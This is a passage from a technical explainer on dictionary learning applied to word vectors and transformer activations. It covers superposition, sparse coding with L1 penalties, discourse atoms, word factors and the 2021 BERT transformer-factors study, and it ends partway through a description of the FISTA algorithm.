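# Dictionary learning on transformer activations before 2023

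## Activations, superposition and sparse coding

Dictionary learning takes a large collection of vectors and finds a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them. Neuroscientists developed the method in the 1990s as a model of how the visual cortex might encode images, and language processing researchers later applied it to word vectors. In 2021 and 2022, researchers first applied it to the internal activations of transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. The 2021 study used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. A pilot in December 2022 used a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while keeping few hidden units active. The experimenters tested it on artificial data whose true directions they knew, and then on a small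 language model.

Both projects started from the problem that a transformer's internal state is a long list of numbers, most of which don't individually represent anything a person could name.

### What a transformer computes for each token

A language model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each vector separately. Each block computes an output from the vectors it receives and adds that output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks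 so far.

An MLP block multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to the stream's length. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and the stream has to carry the results of all of them.

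An activation vector is the list of numbers that the network computes for one token at one place, in the residual stream or in an MLP's hidden layer. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything in particular, which undermines the obvious approach of interpreting a vector one coordinate at a time. One could rotate the whole space, compensate in every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates.

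The argument fails for the hidden layer of an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and rotating the activations first would change the output. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) said that such a layer has a privileged basis and reserved the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents, though the question may not have a simple answer.

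### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

One explanation drops the assumption that a network's concepts line up with its neurons. It defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, which can be any direction. The term is hard to define more precisely, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in their 2022 paper without committing to any. If features with directions f₁, f₂ and so on are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation vector is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …. Only the representation has to be linear. Whether a passage is in German may depend on its tokens in a complicated way, but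 the network records the result by adding a multiple of one direction.

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular. Features represented by such directions interfere with each other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature at strength 1 along one also registers at strength 0.1 along the other. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few are active at once, so the interference seldom adds up, and a nonlinear function can filter out many of the small values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features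 than possible patterns of active features. Polysemantic neurons then follow from the pigeonhole principle, because there are not enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The idea of superposition is older than the interest in transformers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces its modern form to early studies of embeddings, the vectors that networks learn for their inputs, by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks trained on artificial data do use superposition. For large language models it is still a hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds equally to both features. The features are not aligned with the neurons,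 but they are perpendicular and there are only two of them in two dimensions, so they are not in superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others, in which the network represents features nonlinearly or has no separate features to find. Dictionary learning can also find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so an interpretable dictionary does not show that superposition was present.

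By late 2026 several researchers had come to doubt that MLP neurons mix unrelated concepts as much as the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata attributed the mixed neurons of early image models mostly to architectural flaws. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but acknowledged that this number comes from preliminary audits and changes with the threshold for weak activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. One neuron in their study adds the name John for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, so its output is the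 same even though the inputs are unrelated. In about 1% or fewer of their sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. The absolute sparsity varies by model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that must be kept falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold.

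This dispute concerns MLP neurons, and the residual stream has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater. So even if the skeptics are right about neurons, interpreting the stream still requires some way to find its directions.

### The sparse linear model

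The assumption behind dictionary learning fits on one line:

x = Φα + ε

Here x is a vector of n numbers, and Φ is a matrix with n rows and d columns, where each column is one dictionary element. α holds d coefficients, one per element, and ε is a small remainder modeled as noise. Most entries of α are zero, and none is negative. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, used exactly this model on word vectors, with n = 300 and d = 1,000. Their dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than the vectors have dimensions. Non-negative coefficients fit the idea that a feature is either absent or present to some degree, since a coefficient of −3 on a "German" feature would be hard to interpret.

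Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard tool for finding directions in data, cannot produce a dictionary with more elements than the data have dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In n dimensions it must stop after n steps, because no perpendicular direction remains, so it cannot produce a thousand elements from 300-dimensional vectors.

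PCA's limit on the number of directions isn't its only problem. Olshausen and Field (1996) argued in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that PCA suits data shaped like a Gaussian cloud, where correlations between pairs of variables are the most important structure, and that photographs of nature are distributed very differently. Independent component analysis, a relative of PCA, doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular, but Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) noted in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* that it still limits their number.

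### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what goes wrong and what sparsity does about it. Take three vectors of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose that every data point is a positive multiple of just one of the three directions, and that all three are equally common, with the same average strength and the same spread of strengths. A plot of the data is a star with three arms, in which the three directions are easy to see. PCA cannot recover them, because the variance is the same along every line through the center. Whichever pair of perpendicular directions it returns will miss at least two of the arms.

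Now suppose somebody supplies the correct dictionary, and the task is only to find the coefficients for the point 2f₁. The answer ought to be 2, 0, 0. But the three vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount c of each changes nothing:

2f₁ = (2 + c)f₁ + cf₂ + cf₃ for every c above 0

All of these are exact, and none uses a negative coefficient. The right answer therefore has the same reconstruction error as infinitely many wrong ones. The same is true of any overcomplete dictionary whose elements span the space, at least if coefficients can be positive or negative.

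The usual remedy is the L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the example that sum is 2 + 3c, which is smallest at c = 0, so minimizing the penalty gives the sparse answer. Counting the nonzero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but minimizing that count requires searching through combinations of elements, while standard methods can solve the L1 problem efficiently.

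Whether the solution is sparse depends on the penalty. If coefficients may take either sign and the penalty is on their squares, the exact solution for 2f₁ with the smallest penalty is 4/3, −2/3, −2/3, which uses every element. Lewicki and Olshausen explained the difference between squared and L1 penalties in terms of probability. A squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, and an L1 penalty to a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, as one would expect of features that are usually absent and occasionally strong.

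The ban on negative coefficients also helps recover the true features here. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the vector is f₁ + f₂, which equals −f₃. Without the ban, a coefficient of −1 on f₃ alone would reconstruct the vector with an L1 penalty of 1, compared with 2 for the true pair.

### The price of the penalty

In practice the data contain noise, and nobody insists on exact reconstruction. The usual procedure is to minimize a sum of two costs, half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients, where λ sets how much sparsity counts. For the point 2f₁, with only f₁ in use at strength a, the quantity to minimize is

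½(a − 2)² + λa

With λ = 0.27, the slope of this expression is a − 2 + 0.27, which is zero at a = 1.73, below the true strength of 2. Setting a = 2 would give a perfect reconstruction and a total loss of 0.54, but a = 1.73 lowers the total to about 0.50.

This shrinkage is systematic. When only one feature is active, its coefficient is too small by exactly λ, and a feature whose true strength is below λ gets a coefficient of zero. This zeroing makes the penalty useful because it removes weak coefficients that reflect noise or interference. The bias on strong coefficients is unwanted, but lowering λ to reduce it lets more weak coefficients back in. Zhang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.3 to 1 and settled on 0.5, for word vectors with an average length of about 7.2.

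### Learning the dictionary too

So far, the dictionary Φ has been given. With Φ fixed, the total cost is convex, so an algorithm for finding the coefficients α cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Learning the dictionary from the data as well is much harder, because Φ and α are then both unknown and the model multiplies them together, which makes the combined problem non-convex. Lewicki and Olshausen compared finding the coefficients for one image to perception, and learning the dictionary to the slower process by which development or evolution shapes a visual system.

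Alternating minimization exploits the fact that each half is manageable while the other stands still. Starting from a random dictionary, the algorithm

1. holds Φ fixed and finds the best sparse coefficients for a batch of vectors;
2. holds those coefficients fixed and adjusts Φ to reduce the reconstruction error;
3. goes back to step 1 with a fresh batch.

The length of the dictionary elements must also be limited. Doubling every element and halving every coefficient leaves Φα unchanged but halves the L1 penalty, so without a limit the elements would keep growing and the penalty would no longer enforce sparsity. Zhang and colleagues capped each element's length at 1. For each batch of 100 word vectors, they ran up to 500 steps of FISTA, a fast iterative method for L1 problems, and then updated the dictionary once. Learning the thousand elements took 200,000 updates, or two to three hours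 on a single graphics card.

The scheme goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on natural images. They wanted to explain why simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale, and conjectured that a brain that described natural scenes sparsely would develop such cells. Their 1996 algorithm minimized squared error plus a sparseness cost. They tried three formulas for this cost, including the absolute value, and got similar results. The algorithm solved for the coefficients of each image patch and updated the dictionary elements by gradient descent after every 100 patches. They trained it on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 4,000 updates, most of the 192 elements had become small oriented edge detectors much like the cells' receptive fields, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the variance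 of the images.

This dictionary had 192 elements, fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, so by pixel count it was not overcomplete, though the algorithm allowed for that. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied overcomplete dictionaries in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. They argued that when elements overlap, making the code sparse selects only the elements needed to represent a given input, so the coefficients are no longer a linear function of the input. A single matrix multiplication cannot compute them, so the first step of the alternation has to solve an optimization problem for every vector.

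In 1996, Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images before relying on it for photographs, a check that bears directly on the later work with transformers. They built the images from components they had chosen, including some that were not perpendicular to one another, and started the dictionary from random values. The algorithm recovered the components. Alternation does not guarantee this in general, because it can settle on a wrong dictionary that no small change improves. Separate theorems were needed to establish when a sparse reconstruction must be the true one.

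## Word senses and word factors in static word vectors, 2012 to 2019

Researchers tried dictionary learning on static word vectors before they tried it on transformers. A static vector is the same in every sentence where its word appears. "Tie" has the same 300 numbers in a fashion review and in a football report, so if the vector encodes both meanings, it must combine them. Ambiguous words are therefore a natural test case for dictionary learning, which splits vectors into parts.

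### One vector per word

The best-known static vectors come from word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) at Google described in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One version predicts a missing word from the four words before it and the four after it. The other, called skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbors from the word itself. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. GloVe, a method from 2014, produces comparable vectors by fitting them to counts of how often pairs of words occur near each other.

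Arithmetic on these vectors can solve many word analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen", provided the search skips the three input words. Those words are often nearer, so the arithmetic is less precise than the example suggests. Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories, five semantic (such as a capital and its country) and nine grammatical (such as an adjective and its superlative). The test also skips the input words, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the expected word.

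Vector arithmetic works on whole directions, and single coordinates mean very little. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) found the coordinates where the GloVe vector for "internet" has its largest values, positive or negative. The words with the largest values on one of these coordinates were "nhl", "writer", "writers", "drama" and "soccer".

### Sparse vectors that people can read

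In 2012 Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell learned sparse, non-negative word vectors directly from co-occurrence statistics. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues started from existing word vectors so that their method would work on any kind. They used sparse coding with an L1 penalty to turn each 300-number GloVe vector into one with 3,000 numbers, over 90% of them zero. They chose 3,000 over 6,000 because the resulting vectors agreed better with human ratings of word similarity. The sparse vectors beat the originals by an average of 4.2 points when used as inputs for text classification and similar tasks.

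A word intrusion test measured whether the new coordinates meant anything. A judge sees the four words that rank highest on one coordinate, mixed with a fifth from the bottom half of its ranking, and has to pick the odd one out. This is easy if the four have something in common. Three judges averaged 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

Subramanian and colleagues replaced the sparse coding step with a sparse autoencoder, five years before the pilot that trained one on a language model. Their network multiplies a word's vector by a matrix, adds a bias and clips each of the 1,000 results to the range from 0 to 1. A second matrix turns those 1,000 numbers into an approximation of the input. The trained network computes all of a word's coefficients in one pass, without solving an optimization problem.

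The training loss adds two sparsity terms to the reconstruction error. One penalizes any hidden unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty by being weakly active for every word, so the other term adds z(1 − z) for each activation z, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest halfway between. They also tried replacing both terms with an L1 penalty, but making it strong enough to produce equally coherent coordinates worsened reconstruction. They also objected that an L1 penalty ignores how activity is spread over the units. If one unit is on for every word and another for none, the penalty is the same as if each were on for half of the words.

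In Subramanian and colleagues' own intrusion test, which used crowd workers and 300 randomly chosen coordinates, the score rose from 22.97% for the original GloVe vectors to 68.35% for the autoencoder's, and from 26.08% to 74.83% for word2vec. The original coordinates scored barely better than guessing. The method of Faruqui and colleagues, rerun with 1,000 elements, reached only 28.18% on GloVe and 41.75% on word2vec, far below the 71% in Faruqui and colleagues' own test. One likely reason is that the earlier test used the coordinates with the greatest variance instead of a random sample. The large gap between the two methods can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings with an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgment, but left the rival method on settings recommended for other purposes.

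Subramanian and colleagues also found a trade-off in dictionary size. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the coordinates became more coherent, but performance on language tasks fell severely. With 500 units, coherence got worse. At the extreme, a dictionary with one element per word would be perfectly readable but would contain no information about how words are related, so readability alone can't determine how large a dictionary should be.

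### A word's vector as a sum of its senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, were less interested in making vectors readable than in what the vector of an ambiguous word contains. Imagine a corpus in which somebody has labeled every "tie" as tie₁ (the garment), tie₂ (the drawn match) and so on, so that each sense gets its own vector. They claimed that the vector learned for the unlabeled word is close to a weighted sum of these hypothetical ones:

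v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + …

In the final version of the paper, published in 2018, the weights are the relative frequencies of the senses. If 80% of the occurrences refer to garments and 20% refer to matches, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

The derivation assumes that each short window of text has a topic, represented by a vector c drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and that a word w appears in the window with probability proportional to exp(c·v(w)). A word is likely when its vector v(w) points in roughly the same direction as c.

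1. If all we know about a window is that it contains w, the topic we should expect is a fixed matrix times v(w). If we know every word in the window, it is another fixed matrix times the average of their vectors.
2. Taking the topic expected from all the words in a window, and averaging it over every window that contains w, must give the topic expected from w alone. So v(w) is approximately a fixed matrix A times the average content of the windows in which w appears.
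3. The windows that contain "tie" are those that contain tie₁ together with those that contain tie₂. Their average is therefore the two separate averages weighted by frequency, and multiplying by A preserves weighted sums.

The main claim is in step 2, that a word's vector is a linear function of its contexts; step 3 is routine. The claim depends on how well the model of text fits. It isn't obvious from how word2vec or GloVe is trained, so it needed an experiment.

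Real corpora don't come with sense labels, so Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words artificially. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either word with a single made-up "pseudoword", and retrained the vectors. They then measured the cosine between each pseudoword's vector and the combination of the two original vectors. The cosine was about 0.9 when they merged few pairs, and still above 0.7 when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary, which also scrambles most of the contexts that the vectors are learned from. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of less than 0.1 in absolute value.

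The 2016 version of the paper had different weights. When they merged two words there, the more frequent one got a weight of about 1, and the weight of the rarer one fell only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. The explanation given there uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose the rare word is r times as frequent as the common one. The merged word is then 1 + r times as frequent as the common word, which lowers its PMI with the common word's companions by log(1 + r). Its PMI with the rare word's companions falls by log(1 + 1/r). Fitting a vector to these lowered values gives

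v ≈ (1 − c₁ log(1 + r))v₁ + (1 − c₂ log(1 + 1/r))v₂

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. For r = 0.01 the second logarithm is about 4.6, so the rare word can keep a substantial weight. Weighting by frequency would leave it with about 1%, which would be very hard to detect in a noisy vector. Both versions have the senses adding up, but they imply quite different things about whether a method could ever find the rare ones.

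### Discourse atoms

The parts that sum to the vector for "tie" cannot be recovered from that vector alone, because it can be split up in infinitely many ways. They can be found only because different words share them. The garment sense of "tie" appears in the same sort of text as "trousers" and "blouse", so all three vectors should contain roughly the same direction. Arora and colleagues therefore sought one dictionary for the whole vocabulary. They called its elements discourse atoms because each should correspond to something a stretch of text can be about.

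They trained 300-dimensional vectors on three billion tokens of Wikipedia, for the 68,430 words that appear at least 1,000 times, and learned 2,000 atoms from them. The algorithm, k-SVD, starts with randomly chosen word vectors as its atoms and alternates between two steps, like the methods of the previous section. With the atoms fixed, it selects at most five for each word. It then revises the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the vectors of the words that use it, subtracts the contributions of their other atoms, and sets the atom to the direction that best fits what remains. Limiting the number of atoms per word avoids the shrinkage of coefficients that an L1 penalty causes. Although k-SVD allows negative coefficients, nearly all of them were positive.

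These are the atoms for two ambiguous words, each shown by three of the words nearest to it:

| Atoms of "tie" | Atoms of "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

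Most of these atoms are recognizable, and they cleanly separate the mechanical spring from the spring that feeds a creek. However, two of the atoms for "tie" concern sport, and the opera atom looks like a mistake. According to the paper, the last atom or two are often wrong. The cap on atoms is the same for every word, and the method does not limit a word with two senses to two atoms, so the number of atoms does not show how many senses a word has.

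Arora and colleagues also ran sparse coding on the atoms, with 200 second-level directions and at most two per atom. The biochemistry atom was approximately a combination of a biology direction and a chemistry direction. This is a reasonable description of biochemistry, but it also shows that what counts as "elementary" depends on the size of the dictionary, since a topic that has its own element in a dictionary of 2,000 may be a mixture in a dictionary of 200.

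### Why two thousand?

Faruqui and colleagues had set the size of their dictionary by task performance. Arora and colleagues chose theirs by checking whether the algorithm kept finding the same atoms. They ran k-SVD five times from different random starts. About two-thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others, meaning an atom with a cosine above 0.85. Two atoms that close tend to have the same ten nearest words. Merging the duplicates and dropping the unstable atoms left 2,376, not many more than in a single run, which they took as a sign that 2,000 was about right.

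Some of the remaining atoms were still meaningless. They removed the 25 atoms used by the most words, because such atoms tended to reflect a bias of the corpus or the vectors. Other discarded atoms grouped the user names of Wikipedia editors, or the surnames of people called Albert. This left 2,095 atoms.

Agreement between runs is good evidence that an atom isn't an accident of the starting point. It is weaker evidence that the atom corresponds to anything real, because all five runs used the same word vectors and the same cap, and a bias in the data can produce the same atom every time. The surnames next to "Albert" are a real regularity of Wikipedia, just not a meaning of any word. (Researchers later compared sparse autoencoders with one another in a similar way.)

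WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses, distinguishes far more senses than there are atoms. But Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, found that beyond a few thousand atoms, additional ones became repetitive. They kept 2,000 and refined them by searching, for each word and each of its atoms, for a small cluster of words close to one another, to the word and to the atom. This method could distinguish the television station Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox, and they used it in building French and Russian versions of WordNet.

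### A police lineup for word senses

Lists of nearby words are hard to score, so Arora and colleagues devised a test modeled on a police lineup. They took 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses in WordNet. Students described each sense by eight related words, such as "handle", "cutting", "split" and "wood" for the tool sense of "axe". The algorithm gets one of the 200 words and a list of 20 senses that mixes the word's true senses with senses of other words. It has to pick out the true ones.

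To pick a word's senses, the algorithm collects the atoms of the word and its inflected forms, usually 10 to 20, and finds the senses whose descriptions fit those atoms best. When it picked four senses per word, 65% of its picks were correct (precision) and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Words had 3.5 true senses on average, so picking four at random would give about 18% precision and 20% recall. Graduate students took the same test, and the algorithm did about as well as the non-native English speakers among them.

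That is a respectable result for a method that uses only 300-dimensional vectors, but the test is fairly forgiving. The false senses come from randomly chosen words, and most will be about a different subject, so the test mainly measures whether the atoms get the subject right and hardly measures fine distinctions. The result also depends on the choice of vectors. In the 2016 version, switching to GloVe lowered precision and recall by less than one percentage point each, but using the vectors of Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell lowered each by 23 points. However, WordNet is an imperfect answer key, since it lacked the algebraic sense of "ring", which the atoms had found.

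None of these tests checked whether the atoms were the right ones. The pseudoword experiment came close, because the experimenters knew which two words had gone into each vector. But it tested only whether the two words' vectors add up to the pseudoword's vector, not whether k-SVD could recover them from the sum.

### Word factors

Zhang and colleagues worked on the same problem in 2019, with visualization as their goal. They thought a fixed cap on the number of elements per word was wrong for this purpose because some words have more aspects than others, so they used an L1 penalty, which lets the number vary. They learned 1,000 elements, which they called word factors, from GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

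To name a factor, they weighted each word's coefficient on it by the word's frequency and read the top words that together made up 20% of the total, usually up to 200 words. One list began "strongest, funniest, largest, longest, oldest", and they called that factor "superlative". Another consisted almost entirely of words like "nationalism" and "liberalism", and they called that factor "ideology". The factors differed from existing word vectors. For example, the nearest word to the "female" factor was "dowager", with a cosine similarity of only 0.56.

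Naming the factors made it possible to display a word as a list of them. "Apple" had four main factors: technology, fruit, dessert and organism. "China" had factors for countries, Chinese places and pottery, the last because the training text did not distinguish "China" from "china". Some surprising results reflected how the vectors were made. "King" had a "bedding" factor in vectors trained on web pages, where people sell king-size mattresses, but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia. In fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words, "sing" scored abnormally high on a factor for verb tense because it happens to end in "ing". These cases are persuasive because someone looking only for plausible meanings would hardly have predicted them, and each has an explanation that can be checked. The researchers checked the one for "king" and found that in Wikipedia the word occurs with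 words about royalty more than 30 times as often as with words about bedding.

They also edited word vectors by adding a factor, which they first multiplied by 4 because factors are much shorter than word vectors. The vector for "king" plus 4 times the "female" factor was closest to "queen". "Hospital" plus 4 times "vehicle" gave "ambulance", and "good" plus 4 times "superlative" gave "best". If the "female" factor is roughly perpendicular to "king", the edited vector still has a cosine of about 0.87 with "king", so the search probably leaves out the starting word, as the word2vec test does. The eight published examples are not enough to show how often such edits work. In one of them, adding a "negative prefix" factor to "unwise" gave "prudent", which is odd because more negation should lead away from "prudent".

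The broadest test used the analogy questions from word2vec. Ordinary vector arithmetic often gives a word close to the right one but in the wrong form. For the word that relates to "cheap" as "worse" relates to "bad", it gives "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". Zhang and colleagues grouped factors that tend to be active on the same words, then required the answer to be more active on the relevant group than the words on the other side of the relation are. For a question about gender, "queen" has to score higher on the "female" group than the male words do. This raised accuracy on GloVe vectors from 72.69% to 77.96%. Most of the gain came from the grammatical categories, which rose from 72.59% to 79.80%, while the semantic ones rose from 72.84% to 75.31%. Skip-gram vectors improved from 72.70% to 76.63%. In three cases, accuracy on a category fell, probably because the grouping had separated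 factors that belonged together.

The result supports the view that the factors line up with distinctions people care about. For each of the 14 categories, a few factors captured the relevant difference, though the categories played no part in learning the dictionary. The gain does not mean that the factors made the vectors better at analogies in general, because the method uses a group of factors matched to each category and so has information about the question that plain arithmetic lacks.

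Zhang and colleagues named more than 90% of the factors themselves after reading the word lists. Unlike Faruqui's and Subramanian's teams, they reported no test with outside judges, so that share is hard to compare with the intrusion scores. Some of the factors they could not identify were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others seemed to collect rare words or common words regardless of meaning. They suspected that word frequency played a role because they had sampled training words in proportion to their frequency.

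All of this work used word vectors that stay the same in every sentence, which Zhang and colleagues named as a limitation of their study. A dictionary can show that the static vector for "apple" combines a fruit sense and a company sense, but not which sense applies in a given sentence. Zhang and colleagues proposed moving on to models with context-dependent vectors, such as BERT. A later revision of the paper says in one sentence, without figures, that the method carried over to several transformer models in preliminary results.

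## How the 2021 study learned a dictionary from BERT

In March 2021, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended sparse coding from static vectors to a transformer, BERT. Two of the four researchers, Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, had worked on the word factors of 2019, and Olshausen had also co-developed the original sparse coding method for natural images. The other two were Zeyu Yun of Berkeley and Yann LeCun of Facebook AI Research and New York University. The four researchers called the elements of their dictionary "transformer factors".

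In BERT, the word "left" enters the first layer with nearly the same vector wherever it occurs, but a few layers later its vector differs between "she left the room" and "the left wing". Yun and colleagues wanted to break down these context-dependent vectors.

### What a probe can find

Most attempts to interpret transformers at the time used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors from one layer of a trained network, leaving the network unchanged. To check whether layer 5 represents parts of speech, researchers run sentences with known parts of speech through the network and train the probe to predict the labels from layer 5's vectors. If the probe does well on new sentences, those vectors contain information about parts of speech.

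Yun and colleagues argued that most probing tasks were too simple to show what a model could do, that the tasks could only confirm structure researchers already had in mind, and that it was hard to tell from them where in the network the model had learned the relevant representation. Other groups had tried to get around these limits with more intricate probes of sentence structure, automatically generated tasks, and plots in which BERT's vectors for one word formed separate clusters for different contexts.

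The main argument for dictionary learning is that it needs no labels. Researchers supply only the activation vectors, then name each dictionary element by reading the passages in which its coefficient is largest. This can find patterns that nobody would have thought to label. For example, one element learned from BERT responded to measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses.

However, the researchers' expectations still influence the names they choose. A name given to a list of passages needs its own test, because choosing it involves no check like a probe's accuracy on new sentences, which can show that a hypothesis was wrong.

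### One dictionary for all the layers

The model was the base version of BERT, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Yun and colleagues ran text through the frozen model and collected each token's vector at each layer. If X⁽ˡ⁾ is the set of vectors from layer l, the training data are

X = X⁽¹⁾ ∪ X⁽²⁾ ∪ … ∪ X⁽¹²⁾

The sparse linear model x = Φα + ε then fits every vector in this pool with the same dictionary Φ, whichever layer the vector came from.

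The 2021 study pooled vectors from different layers because of BERT's skip connections, the additions that make up the residual stream. Because of them, the vector at layer 8 still contains whatever layer 3 added. If layer 3 represents a feature by adding a multiple of some direction, the same direction should reveal that feature at layer 8.

This is only approximately true of BERT. After each addition, BERT applies layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The rescaling shrinks the earlier contributions without changing their directions. The learned multipliers differ between coordinates, so they change the directions somewhat.

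Pooling the layers makes each factor the same direction at every layer, so its coefficients at different layers can be compared directly. With a separate dictionary for each layer, the elements at layer 4, for example, would first have to be matched to those at layer 8. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, gave much the same reason for training a single sparse autoencoder on all the layers of a model. They also pointed out that squared error favors the layers with the largest vectors, so they measured error relative to the variance of the vectors. Layer normalization makes this bias less of a problem in BERT.

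The published code seems to differ slightly from the description. It collects vectors from every other layer, according to *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, an informal account by credwood, who adapted the code to other models. This fits the published examples, which come from even-numbered layers, including a layer 0 that is presumably BERT's input embedding.

### The two optimization problems

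Training alternates between coefficients and dictionary, as in the earlier work. Let the columns of X now be a batch of activation vectors, and let the columns of A be their coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on. With the dictionary fixed, the first problem is to choose A to minimize

½‖X − ΦA‖² + λ Σᵢ‖αᵢ‖₁, with no coefficient below zero

This is half the squared error plus the L1 penalty, summed over the batch. With the coefficients fixed, the second problem is to choose Φ to minimize

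½‖(X − ΦA)Ω‖², with no dictionary element longer than 1

Ω is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each vector in the batch is 1/√f, where f is the frequency of the vector's token in the text. The formula printed in the paper has ΦΩA instead, but the dimensions don't match, because a diagonal matrix in that position needs one entry per dictionary element. The corrected version agrees with credwood's description of the code, in which the weights apply to each token's error.

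Because the formula squares the errors, a weight of 1/√f on an error becomes 1/f on its square. Suppose one word makes up 5% of the text and another makes up 0.005%. In batches of 200, the first appears about ten times per batch and the second about once every hundred batches, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Dividing each squared error by the word's frequency cancels this ratio, so over many batches each word in the vocabulary has about the same influence on the dictionary. Yun and colleagues gave this as their aim, and the weighting addresses the frequency effect that Zhang and colleagues had suspected in their word factors. The drawback is that a single occurrence of a very rare word can change the dictionary a lot.

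### Finding the coefficients with FISTA

The first problem has no closed-form solution, so Yun and colleagues used FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Beck and Teboulle introduced it in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (2009) and tested it on sharpening blurred photographs. For a single vector x, FISTA starts from initial coefficients, such as all zeros, and repeats three operations.

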